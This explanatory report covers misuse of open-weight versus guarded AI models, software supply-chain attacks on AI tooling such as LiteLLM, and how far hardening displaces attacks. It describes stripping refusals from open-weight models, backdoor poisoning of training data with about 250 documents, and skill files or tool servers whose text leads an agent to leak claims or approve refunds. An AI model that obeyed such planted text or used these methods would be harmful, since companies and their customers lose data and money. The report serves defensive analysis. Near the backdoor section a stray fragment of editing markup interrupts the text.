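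The only safeguards left are the refusals trained into the weights, and these are easy to remove. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that current safeguards of this kind typically fail against the range of changes a user can make. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users have neither the skill nor the motive to make these changes. But *Open Technical Problems* reports thousands of open-weight text models that have already been fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, so for most purposes an attacker only needs to choose one and download it.

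Sometimes even that is unnecessary. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese models for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, and safeguards hardly got in its way. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but complied after a few repeated attempts. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques defeated the safeguards of GLM-5.3, a newer Chinese model, between 64% and 100% of the time, and that the same attacks never worked on safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, but AISI's results point the same way.

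Running a model privately also exposes the attacker less than any other substitute. No provider sees the requests, and *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that investigators will struggle to trace an attack to a particular open-weight model.

Using another model can cost very little. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 a task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Those prices are for a hosted service, and an attacker who wants privacy has to rent or buy hardware. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) argues that open weights replace a provider's fees with the costs of computing, engineering and checking results, including false leads.

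### How the next-best option limits hardening

Suppose the work an attacker wants costs *m* on a guarded model, plus *h* to get past its protection, and the cheapest alternative that gives the same result costs *s*. He pays the smaller of *m* + *h* and *s*, so raising *h* increases what he pays only until *h* reaches *s* − *m*.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the database thief needs one working exploit. Using the guarded model would cost him $200, plus $300 to defeat its safeguards. An open-weight model needs no such effort but fails more often, so getting the exploit with it would cost $1,000. He uses the guarded model and pays $500. If the provider's hardening raises the cost of defeating the safeguards to $800, the two options cost the same. If it raises that cost to $8,000, he uses the open-weight model and still pays $1,000. The hardening has added $500 to his costs, which won't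 discourage someone who expects $50,000 for the database but would discourage a fraudster who needed the exploit for something worth $700.

At least until the alternatives change, hardening past that point benefits only the provider, which no longer has criminals using its product. If a better open-weight model cuts *s* to $400, the thief will prefer the open-weight model even to the guarded model as it was at the start.

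The attacker's cheapest alternative may be another service from the same provider. If a $50 fine-tuning job yields an equally capable model without refusals, making the chat box harder to jailbreak does little against an attacker who can prepare the training file. This case is easier to defend because one company owns both routes and can divide its effort between them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) uses the same reasoning to argue against restricting open weights, since restrictions would leave fine-tuning on closed models as vulnerable as before. That is a good argument for guarding fine-tuning services but a weaker one for leaving open weights unrestricted, because a closed provider can improve its checks or withdraw the service, and nobody can do either with a published model.

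Tom Uren applies the substitution argument to restricted cyber models in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026). He agrees with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States and Britain, that governments and developers can no longer confine these models' capabilities to well-meaning users.

The argument becomes dangerous when developers apply it to their own releases. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes broad agreement that an open release should be judged by its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to what is already available. Each developer can then truthfully say that its model adds little risk beyond the last one. The report warns that many small increases could add up to a large risk. In the terms used above, each such release slightly lowers *s*, and *s* limits what all the other developers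 can achieve by hardening.

An attacker can also use more than one model. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) assumes that he has a weaker model without safeguards and a stronger one with them, and treats the two as complementary. If he can use each for the parts of a job it will do, he may achieve more than he could with either alone. Hardening the stronger model can then still reduce what he can do, even though the weaker one can already handle much of the work.

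### Tasks with no equal substitute

The cap is lower when the alternatives are better, and the best closed models remain ahead. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the leading open-weight models lagged by an average of four months on its general capabilities index. For cyber work, AISI's July figures and those in Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) mostly show longer lags.

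| Measure | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index | Leading models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI's narrow cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI's simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

AISI had measured a cyber lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed by July. Epoch AI's October figure comes from different tests, so it can't show whether the gap has widened again.

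A few months can separate a model that does a task half the time from one that can't do it at all. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July, and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. One test gave each model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs from web pages. The strongest models produced the most serious outcome, an exploit that lets an attacker run any code, for 20 of the flaws on average, while Kimi K3 did so for none. On the whole test, which also gives credit for intermediate steps, Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 76.2% for the leading American models according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

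In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the best models reached step 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and a criminal who can try ten times may need to succeed only once. The institutes had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards for these comparisons, so the difference in scores is roughly the extra capability that those safeguards keep from attackers, if they work.

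On other tasks the difference is small. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, citing a WIRED report, says that in tests by the firm Vals, a restricted OpenAI model met about 81% of the goals in two simulated break-ins and a DeepSeek model met 73%. Most of the difference came from the harder break-in, where the attacker had to go through one company to reach another. OpenAI's model met 27 of the 31 goals there, and DeepSeek's met 21. An attempt cost $17 to $46 with OpenAI's model and $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's.

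How much a provider's hardening achieves depends on what the attacker is trying to do. A refund fraudster needs a model that can write a convincing complaint about a product, and many models can do that. A thief trying to steal a company's database may need the most capable model available, particularly if the company's network is well defended.

AISI built such a network, called Zero Energy, with no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took it over in every completed run with their cyber safeguards off, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had not yet tried other developers' models on it, but open-weight models that trail by half a year would probably fail, since GPT-5.6 Sol did. The median cost of a success was $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models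 crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Those costs would not keep many criminals out, so the safeguards and the limits on access would have to. The network had no human defenders, though, and a mistake in its router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

Two results suggest that a provider relying on its model having no equal should expect one before long. Kimi K3 failed to produce a single top-severity exploit for Chrome. Three months later, in October, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 had built working exploits for six releases of Firefox at roughly $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 had the help of security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

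In the meantime, hardening gives defenders a period when they can use the strongest models and most criminals can't. Fasano and colleagues say that defenders with early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, and that GLM-5.3 brought comparable abilities to everyone else about five months after the announcement. That period permanently reduces the thief's options only where software owners have installed the fixes by the time he gets his model.

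## Attacks through packages, models, skill files and vendors

A thief who wants the household-goods company's customer database can attack one of its suppliers instead of the company itself. Many other firms use the same gateway package, so one malicious version would reach all of them. The company already trusts the gateway with its provider key and all its traffic to the model, so a malicious version would have access to both as soon as it was installed. The company's testers probably wouldn't notice, because they write hostile tickets and watch how the agent responds, and malicious code can copy the key without changing the agent's replies.

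Most attacks of this kind go through the same steps:

1. The attacker takes control of a component, or publishes a new one.
2. He releases a malicious version.
3. A victim installs it, often automatically.
4. The malicious part runs.
5. It finds something valuable and sends it to him.
6. He uses what he has stolen.

An attack through a supplier can fail at any step. A stolen password may not work without a second login check, or the registry that distributes the component may remove the malicious release. The victim may stay on an older version, or never use the part that contains the malicious code. The victim's computer may hold no secrets, or be unable to contact the attacker's server. Finally, the owner may cancel the stolen keys before anyone uses them. Stopping the attack at either of the first two steps protects every customer of the supplier, while stopping it later protects only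 that victim.

### The LiteLLM gateway

LiteLLM, an open-source package that lets a program send requests to many providers' models, is a real counterpart to the company's gateway. Developers install it 15 to 20 million times a week from PyPI, the public registry of Python packages.

The March 2026 attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the attack to a campaign known as TeamPCP. On 19 March, the attackers used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy that collected passwords and access tokens wherever it ran. By the next day, they were using stolen tokens to republish other people's packages on npm, the JavaScript package registry, with malware that stole more tokens. By 23 March, they had reached Checkmarx, a security firm.

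LiteLLM scanned its code with Trivy as part of its release process. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that the process fetched the malicious version of Trivy because LiteLLM had not specified which version to use. The scanner ran in the same environment as everything else, and that environment held long-lived publishing passwords that a scanner doesn't need. On 24 March, the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI without changing the project's source code.

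The first version ran its malicious code only when a program loaded the gateway. The second, uploaded 13 minutes later, added a file that Python reads every time it starts, so installing the package was enough. Both collected cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets.

The startup file also exposed the attack. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how a plugin for connecting tools to a code editor fetched the new LiteLLM as a dependency. The malware started a second copy of Python, which read the startup file and started a third, and so on until the computer crashed. InfoQ (2026) cites the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's remark that without this mistake in the attackers' code, the malware would have gone unnoticed for much longer.

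Accounts disagree on how long the versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* says 46 minutes and counts 46,996 downloads. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says 2 hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads. None of them explains the difference. PyPI runs the registry, but FutureSearch used PyPI's own download records and gives a precise time for the quarantine. On either count, about half of LiteLLM installations took whichever version was newest. PyPI puts the share at 40–50%, and FutureSearch's count would make it about 60%, assuming the same normal rate of installation.

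Downloads overstate the number of victims, because an automated system may download the same package many times a day. The harm is harder to count than the downloads. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data in August and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains. A company's domain can appear in the archive even if nobody broke into the company. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* notes that estimates of the scale vary considerably.

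Fortune (2026) reports that Mercor, a startup that supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, confirmed a breach linked to the LiteLLM attack. Meta then suspended its work with Mercor, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), and a class action affecting more than 40,000 people followed. Unconfirmed reports suggest that the thieves also obtained information about the developers' training methods. If so, they got it through a security scanner, a gateway and a data supplier, without breaking into an AI developer.

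The hypothetical cost comparison for refund fraud assumed that an attacker would spend $20,000 preparing a poisoned package. The attackers who poisoned LiteLLM may have spent very little extra to do so, because they got its publishing password while attacking Trivy. In a chain like this, what attackers steal in one attack can spare them the fixed cost of the next.

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March, but attackers compromised it again on 21 October. Help Net Security reports that this time they used the GitHub accounts of three LiteLLM engineers. They used one account to change and start the release process, another to approve the release, and the third to delete records. The malicious version stayed on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes. A container image, which packages the gateway with everything it needs to run, was available for 2 hours and 34 minutes.

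LiteLLM believes the attackers took the engineers' access tokens from the logs of its own internal gateway, which was reachable from the internet. LiteLLM had seen Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, sometimes include a user's GitHub token in text that passed through a gateway. If the gateway logged that text, it also logged the token.

The AI component mattered more in October than in March. The March attack would have worked on any popular package, and three days later the same campaign hit Telnyx, a package for telephone services. In October, an AI tool may have leaked the tokens that let the attackers in, and AI was also part of what they wanted. About four and a half hours after the malware sent out its first stolen data, researchers at the security firm Wiz saw the attackers testing whether stolen Amazon keys gave access to language models.

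### Other poisoned packages

Other attacks in 2026 reached AI developers through software they had every reason to trust.

| Package and date | Entry point | Reach | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, 24 March | PyPI password stolen through Trivy | 47,000 to 119,000 downloads | Quarantined after 40 minutes to 2½ hours |
| TanStack, May | A library installed by OpenAI employees | Two devices at OpenAI | No figure published for OpenAI |
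| Tensorlake, 8 October | Malicious release on npm | About 12,000 downloads in a normal week | Detected after about 11 minutes |
| LiteLLM, 21 October | Three engineers' GitHub tokens | About 23 million downloads in a normal week | Removed from PyPI after 1 hour 44 minutes |
| Microsoft Agent Framework, 17 November | Access to publish on PyPI | Roughly 150 downloads, by one estimate | Quarantined after 31 minutes; a second version after about 8 |

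The reach column mixes actual download counts with normal download figures, so readers can't use it to rank the attacks. The Microsoft estimate, from TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*, is the normal download rate multiplied by the time the hijacked version was available, and it assumes that everyone downloaded the newest version.

In the TanStack case, malware in a common JavaScript library reached two OpenAI employees' devices. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says that the attackers stole a limited number of credentials from code repositories, and that the company found no evidence of access to user data. Those repositories also held certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI. The company replaced them, so everyone using its Mac apps had to update. OpenAI had been introducing a setting that refuses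 very new packages, but these two devices did not have it yet.

Tensorlake sells isolated environments for running AI agents safely. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) explains that the isolation didn't help because the malware ran while developers were installing Tensorlake's package on their own computers, before any agent entered the protected environment. The malware could also monitor a stolen GitHub token and, under some circumstances, wipe the victim's home directory if the owner cancelled the token. A victim should therefore disconnect the computer before cancelling anything.

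None of these three attacks depended on AI. Popular agent packages make good targets because they run on machines with access to cloud keys and model accounts, but the malware would have worked just as well in a charting package.

### Package names that models invent

When a language model writes code, it may recommend a package that doesn't exist. An attacker can then register the name, without needing a maintainer's password, and wait for someone to follow the advice. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) gives the example of "securehashlib", a plausible name for a package that protects passwords.

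The largest early study is *We Have a Package for You!*, by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and others, presented at USENIX Security 2025. According to *PackMonitor* (2026), the researchers asked 16 models around 40,000 programming questions and collected more than a million package recommendations. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7% of those recommended by open models did not exist. These figures measure how often models recommended nonexistent packages whose names attackers could register, not how many people installed malware.

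An attacker needs package names that models invent repeatedly, because users may never install a package whose name a model invented only once. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) found that newer models' mistakes were less useful for this purpose. Across the answers of five models, 47 of 403 distinct Python module names were invented, but the models tended to make one-off mistakes rather than repeat the same false name. Registering a name costs almost nothing, though, so an attacker could register thousands and profit from the few that recur. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), which tests models from this year, gives a similar conclusion in its title.

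PackMonitor monitors package names while the model is writing, so that the model never recommends a package that doesn't exist. This works well until an attacker registers one of the made-up names, because a check against the current registry would then approve it. A list of packages that the company has already reviewed is safer, because an attacker can't add a package to it.

The AI component matters a great deal here because the model supplies the package name. It may matter more when a coding agent also runs the installation command, because a programmer might have questioned an unfamiliar package.

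### Model files and training data

Companies also download models. The household-goods company might take a small free model from a public hub to sort complaints by subject. The download can be dangerous in two ways, one of which has little to do with AI.

Some older model files use a Python format called pickle, which stores instructions for rebuilding an object. Python follows those instructions when it loads the file, and an attacker can include any command in them. Security firms have found malicious pickle files on Hugging Face, the best-known hub. The same attack works on any program that loads pickle files from untrusted sources. A newer format, safetensors, stores the model's numbers and a description of how to arrange them, with no instructions to run.

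An attacker can also train a *backdoor* into a model's weights, so that the model behaves normally until it sees a particular phrase and then does something else. A safe file format doesn't remove the backdoor, because it is part of the weights. Ordinary tests are unlikely to find it unless the tester happens to use the phrase.

text's absence of one, so none needs fixing.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
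An attacker may be able to plant a backdoor without altering the model directly, by writing some of the text it learns from. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 documents were enough to teach a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This held at every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), with training data ranging from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

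Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training text. At 0.1%, for example, that would mean writing 6 million tokens for the smallest dataset and 260 million for the largest. If the number of documents needed is fixed, the larger model is no harder to poison. 250 documents of 1,000 tokens each would make up about 0.004% of the smallest dataset and 0.0001% of the largest.

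This finding removes one reason to think large models are safe, but it doesn't make poisoning a practical way to steal. The researchers put the documents into the training data themselves. A real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters, wait months for a finished model, and hope that later safety training left the backdoor in place. Producing gibberish is also much simpler than approving a refund, and the leading models are far larger than 13 billion parameters. Nobody was harmed, so there is no detection time to report, but a real backdoor of this kind could stay hidden until somebody used the phrase.

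The household-goods company would be at greater risk if it fine-tuned a model on its old support tickets, because customers write them. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. A fraudster could file a few hundred complaints that all contain the same odd phrase and describe a refund paid without checks. Whether that would work on this company's model is unknown, but reviewing the tickets before training would take little effort.

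### Skill files and tool servers

Public marketplaces let anyone publish skill files and tool servers, so an attacker who uses them doesn't need to steal a maintainer's account. He can publish something that looks useful, such as a skill for handling warranty claims, and wait for companies to install it. Security researchers have found malicious entries in these marketplaces.

If the skill contains code, the attack is much the same as with a package. A text-only skill does harm only when a model follows the text, so the attack depends on the AI component. A malware scanner would not flag the warranty skill described earlier, which sends a copy of each claim to an outside address, because the instruction is ordinary English. To catch it, a reviewer has to know the company's business well enough to recognise that the address is wrong.

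A supplier that runs a tool server on its own computers can change the tools' descriptions or replies at any time, without sending the customer a new version. The company could approve a courier's tracking tool in January, and by March the same tool could be returning replies to the agent saying that every parcel was lost and every customer deserves a refund. A repeat test would detect the change only if the server returned malicious content during the test.

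Tool connections also bring in ordinary packages. At FutureSearch, an MCP plugin installed the malicious version of LiteLLM because it depended on LiteLLM. There is no sign that the plugin itself was malicious. FutureSearch counted 2,337 packages on PyPI that depended on LiteLLM, so a company may be running it without having chosen to install it.

### Vendors with access

Some suppliers hold the company's data, or a token that opens its systems, without ever sending it software. An attacker who compromises one of these suppliers can steal from the company without breaking into anything it owns.

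Salesloft's Drift powered an AI chatbot on many corporate websites. Customers connected it to Salesforce, where companies keep records of sales and support cases, and Drift held tokens for those connections. Attackers stole the tokens and used them to copy data from Salesforce between 8 and 18 August 2025. A Google analyst quoted in Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* said that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected and that the attackers had used a program to automate the theft from each one.

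The attackers searched for credentials that would let them into Amazon's cloud and the data service Snowflake, according to *UNC6395 Targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth Token Theft Campaign* (2025), a notice from ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team. Wiz reports that they also used Drift tokens to enter a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes on 9 August.

Salesloft announced a security issue on 20 August, 12 days after the theft began. Krebs on Security (2025) points out that Salesloft's alert asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not mention that attackers had already stolen the tokens. Customers learned that from Google on 26 August. The poisoned packages lasted minutes or hours, partly because anyone could download and inspect them. Nobody outside Salesloft and Salesforce could inspect the misuse of a token, and to Salesforce that misuse looks like normal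 Drift activity.

The attackers used stolen tokens, so they did not have to deceive the chatbot. Tokens stolen from a calendar app would have worked the same way if customers had given the app the same access. Even a perfect result on an injection test of Drift in July 2025 would not have protected customers from the attack in August.

AI was even less relevant to the breach at Mixpanel, an analytics firm that tracked use of OpenAI's developer website. All Things How's *OpenAI severs Mixpanel over breach that exposed API user data* reports that the attackers got in through text-message phishing, which Mixpanel detected on 8 November 2025. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) says Mixpanel learned on 9 November that someone had exported a dataset, and gave OpenAI a copy of it on 25 November. OpenAI told the public the next day.

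The dataset included names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers, but no conversations, passwords or keys. OpenAI did not publish the number of people affected. It first described them as users of its developer service, then added in December that they included some ChatGPT users who had filed help tickets. Attackers can do little with such data alone, but they would probably use it for phishing, since an email that includes a developer's name and correct account identifier is more convincing.

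### Which step each defence blocks

No single defence covers the whole sequence from takeover to theft.

| Defence | Step it blocks | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Replacing a release with one the supplier didn't sign | Malware that the supplier's own process signs |
| Provenance records | Passing off a build from another source | Records that nobody checks |
| Version pinning | Automatic installation of a new release | The next deliberate update |
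| Waiting period | Installation before others find the malware | Malware that stays hidden for longer |
| Isolation | Access to secrets elsewhere on the system | Whatever the component needs for its own work |
| Limited credentials | Profitable use of stolen keys | Misuse within the limits |

A *signature* is a mathematical proof that the holder of a particular key approved a file. If LiteLLM's release process had signed its files, a signature check would have rejected the malicious versions from March, because the attackers bypassed that process. FutureSearch argued that PyPI's Trusted Publishers would also have prevented the attack. It ties uploads to a specific release process, so a stolen PyPI password is useless. An attacker has to take over the process instead, which happened in October. LiteLLM writes that its own release pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version,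 so the malware carried a valid signature.

Requiring a second person to approve each release didn't help in October either, because the attackers had the second person's account. It would have stopped an attacker who had only one account.

A *provenance record* describes where a release came from and how the supplier built it. The October record for the container image gave its source as "Berri-AI/litellm", while the real project is "BerriAI/litellm". A program comparing the two names would have rejected the image, though an engineer might have missed the hyphen. If the attackers had put their code in the real project, the names would have matched.

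*Version pinning* means naming the exact version to install, and ideally its checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. Pinning would have protected many people in March. FutureSearch found that 2,054 of the 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, or 88%, allowed the malicious versions. LiteLLM's official container image used pinned versions and was not affected. In October the image itself was malicious, and labels such as "latest" and "main-stable" pointed to it. Customers who followed those labels instead of pinning an earlier version received the malware.

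Pinning dependencies to exact versions gives limited protection. A developer who pins versions for his own builds doesn't protect people who install his package elsewhere, because their installs follow the wider version ranges he publishes. A pinned package also keeps its old security flaws until someone updates it, and that update may be malicious.

A *waiting period* reduces that last risk by refusing any release younger than, say, three days. It would have blocked every attack in the table whose duration is known, since the longest of these lasted less than three hours. But somebody still has to find the malware. In March an early user found it because his computer crashed, and under a universal waiting period he would not have installed it yet. Security firms reduce this problem by scanning new releases without relying on victims, but an attacker could write malware that does nothing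 suspicious for a week. PyPI also warns that waiting delays urgent repairs, so some update tools skip the wait for security fixes.

*Isolation* limits what malicious code can reach once it runs. LiteLLM has since planned separate environments for testing, scanning and publishing, so that the publishing password would no longer be in the same environment as a scanner. Isolation has to cover the moment of installation, as Tensorlake's customers discovered. It also can't keep a component away from what it legitimately uses. The household-goods company can stop its gateway from reading the customer database, but the gateway needs the provider key to work.

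Companies can also block a component from contacting unapproved addresses, so that it can't send stolen data to attackers. But according to Datadog, if the Trivy malware couldn't reach the attackers' server, it tried to create a public repository in the victim's own GitHub account and upload the data there. This could get around the block, because few software companies could keep working without access to GitHub.

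*Limited credentials* reduce the value of a successful theft. In Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026), Eric Paulsen of the firm Coder recommends credentials that expire within an hour. The October thieves began testing Amazon keys after about four and a half hours, when such keys would already have expired. But the malware in Microsoft's package also requested new tokens from cloud services, so cancelling the stored passwords would not have been enough. Researchers could not confirm that any service had issued one. For the household-goods company, a spending limit on the provider key would cap the bill if someone stole the key, but it would not stop a malicious gateway from reading customers' messages as they pass through.

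Pinning and signatures would not have protected Drift's customers, because the attack involved no malicious release. The customers could have given Drift access to fewer records and removed passwords from their support cases. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel after the breach and began wider security reviews of its vendors. It could also have sent Mixpanel less data from the start, since an analytics firm can count website visits without knowing the visitors' names.

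## Whether hardening has moved attacks in practice

Attackers got into LiteLLM again in October 2026, this time through engineers' GitHub accounts instead of a stolen PyPI password. LiteLLM had rebuilt its release process between the two attacks, so the hardening may have led the attackers to change their route. But the October attackers could also have been different people who would have used the GitHub accounts anyway, and we can't tell which from one case.

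*Displacement* is a rise in attacks elsewhere caused by hardening one target or route. Good evidence of it shows that attacks fell where the defender added the defence, that they rose soon afterwards on another route or target the same attackers could use, and that they did not rise as much in a comparison group the defence could not have affected. Most accounts of displacement lack the comparison group, and without one, a general growth in crime looks just like attackers changing route. The same three measurements can reveal the opposite effect, *diffusion of benefits*, which is a fall in attacks on targets that nobody hardened.

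### The weighted displacement quotient

Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, turned this reasoning into a single number. Their *weighted displacement quotient* needs crime counts from three areas, before and after a defence is in place: the protected area *A*, the area *B* where crime might go, and a comparison area *C*. Cahill (2011), in *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement From Public Housing*, gives the formula as

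WDQ = (*B*₁/*C*₁ − *B*₀/*C*₀) / (*A*₁/*C*₁ − *A*₀/*C*₀)

where 0 means before and 1 means after. If the defence worked, the bottom line is negative, because crime in *A* fell relative to *C*. A relative rise in *B* then makes the quotient negative, which indicates displacement, and a relative fall makes it positive, which indicates diffusion. At −1, the extra crime in *B* cancels out everything the defence prevented in *A*.

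Suppose the household-goods company installs a filter on its chat box and counts fraudulent refunds for the month before and the month after.

| Fraudulent refunds | Month before | Month after |
|---|---|---|
| Chat box (*A*) | 100 | 50 |
| Support tickets (*B*) | 50 | 75 |
| Similar shops that changed nothing (*C*) | 200 | 250 |

Fraud at the other shops grew by a quarter. At that rate, the company would have had 125 frauds through the chat box and 62.5 through tickets without the filter. With the filter, it had 50 and 75. The filter therefore prevented 75 frauds through the chat box, and tickets had 12.5 more than expected. The quotient is (0.30 − 0.25)/(0.20 − 0.50), or about −0.17, which means that about a sixth of the prevented fraud moved to tickets. The raw changes, a fall of 50 frauds through the chat box and a rise of 25 through tickets, would put that share at half because they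 leave out the growth in fraud.

Even that sixth could be due to chance. A monthly count that averages 62.5 typically varies by about 8 in either direction, so an excess of 12.5 is not very unusual. The quotient has no margin of error, and Cahill warns that its results are only descriptive.

The choice of comparison group can also make the result wrong. Suppose fraudsters driven away by the filter committed the extra 50 frauds at the other shops. Then fraud was not growing, and the right comparison figure for both months is 200. The quotient becomes −0.5, and it leaves out the 50 frauds displaced to the other shops. A comparison group has to be similar enough to share the general trend but out of reach of the displaced attackers, and such a group is hard to find for attacks over the internet.

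The answer may also depend on the area and period the researcher measures. Cahill applied the quotient to crime around public housing that American cities were rebuilding, using two rings around each site, one reaching 1,000 feet and the other 2,000. In Washington, the quotient consistently indicated diffusion across different rings and periods. In Milwaukee, the results were mixed, and some quotients indicated displacement.

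### British card fraud after Chip and PIN

Payment cards provide the longest record of what happens after a defender hardens one route. Chip and PIN, which became mandatory in Britain in 2005, replaced the magnetic stripe and signature with a chip that is difficult to copy and a secret number. It protected purchases in shops, but not purchases by internet, phone or post, which require only the card's details, or purchases in countries whose terminals still read the stripe.

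The first results looked like partial displacement. Pinsent Masons' *Chip and PIN sends card fraud online in the UK* (2005) reports that losses from remote purchases rose from £70.2 million in the first half of 2004 to £90.6 million in the first half of 2005, while total card fraud fell from £252.6 million to £219.4 million. All other card fraud must have fallen by £53.6 million. Even if the entire increase in remote fraud came from criminals who had moved away from shops, it offset only 38% of that fall.

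The true share was probably lower, because remote fraud was already growing. The Register (2005) reported that it rose by 24% in 2004. At that rate, it would have reached about £87 million in the first half of 2005, only £3.6 million less than the actual figure. However, part of the 2004 growth may itself have been displacement, since banks were already issuing chip cards that year.

The next few years were much worse. The table combines figures from The Register for 2004, from PYMNTS (2011) for 2006 to 2010, and from UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). The amounts are not adjusted for inflation.

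| Losses on UK cards (£ million) | 2004 | 2006 | 2008 | 2010 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote purchases | 150.8 | 212.7 | 328.4 | 226.9 | 423.5 |
| Counterfeit cards | 129.7 | 98.6 | 169.8 | 47.6 | 4.7 |
| Lost or stolen cards | 114.4 | 68.5 | 54.1 | 44.4 | 109.8 |
| All card fraud | 504 | 427.0 | 609.9 | 365.4 | 594.9 |

The apparent success of Chip and PIN would have depended on when it was assessed. In 2006 it would have looked like a success with some displacement. By 2008 card fraud was a fifth higher than before the change, which could have suggested that criminals had more than made up for what they lost. By 2010 total card fraud was at its lowest for a decade.

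The evidence for displacement abroad is fairly strong. Criminals could still copy a British card's magnetic stripe and use the copy in a country without chip terminals. Losses abroad nearly doubled, from £117.1 million in 2006 to £230.1 million in 2008, and this rise accounted for more than 60% of the increase in card fraud over those two years. Losses abroad then fell to £93.9 million by 2010. Light Blue Touchpaper's *UK bank fraud up by 11% in 2012* notes that counterfeit fraud only really began to fall in 2009, which the industry attributed to the spread of chip terminals in other countries. This pattern suggests displacement rather than general growth in crime, since the fraud rose where the magnetic stripe still worked and fell as chip terminals spread.

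The evidence is weaker for remote purchases because people were also buying far more online. MPA's *2008 fraud figures announced by APACS* reports that remote fraud rose by 243% between 2001 and 2008, while online shopping grew by 524%. Fraud per pound of online shopping fell by roughly 45%, although the fraud figure includes phone and mail orders and the shopping figure doesn't. Criminals who had never stolen from shops might have taken up online fraud simply because there was more online shopping to steal from.

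Evidence from after 2008 also suggests that fraud doesn't always move to another route when one is hardened. As counterfeiting abroad became harder, losses from counterfeit cards fell by £122 million in two years. Losses from remote purchases should have risen if the counterfeiters had switched to them, but they fell by £101 million. Banks had started asking online shoppers for a password, so defenders were hardening both routes at once.

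Some of the fraud losses may have shifted to customers, though. Light Blue Touchpaper points out that these statistics cover the losses of banks and merchants, but not those of customers whose banks refused to refund them. When the online passwords arrived, some banks also changed their terms to make customers liable for payments that used one. A bank could therefore record a smaller loss from the same theft by making the customer pay.

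More recent figures show criminals working harder on the same route. Between 2016 and 2025, losses from remote purchases fell slightly, from £432.3 million to £423.5 million, while the number of cases rose from 1.4 million to 3.2 million. The average loss per case dropped from £300 to £132. Banks now send many customers a one-time passcode to confirm a purchase, and criminals trick customers into revealing it. UK Finance says the codes have still driven down the average loss. Criminals have improved their attack on this interface instead of moving to another, but the attack now takes more work.

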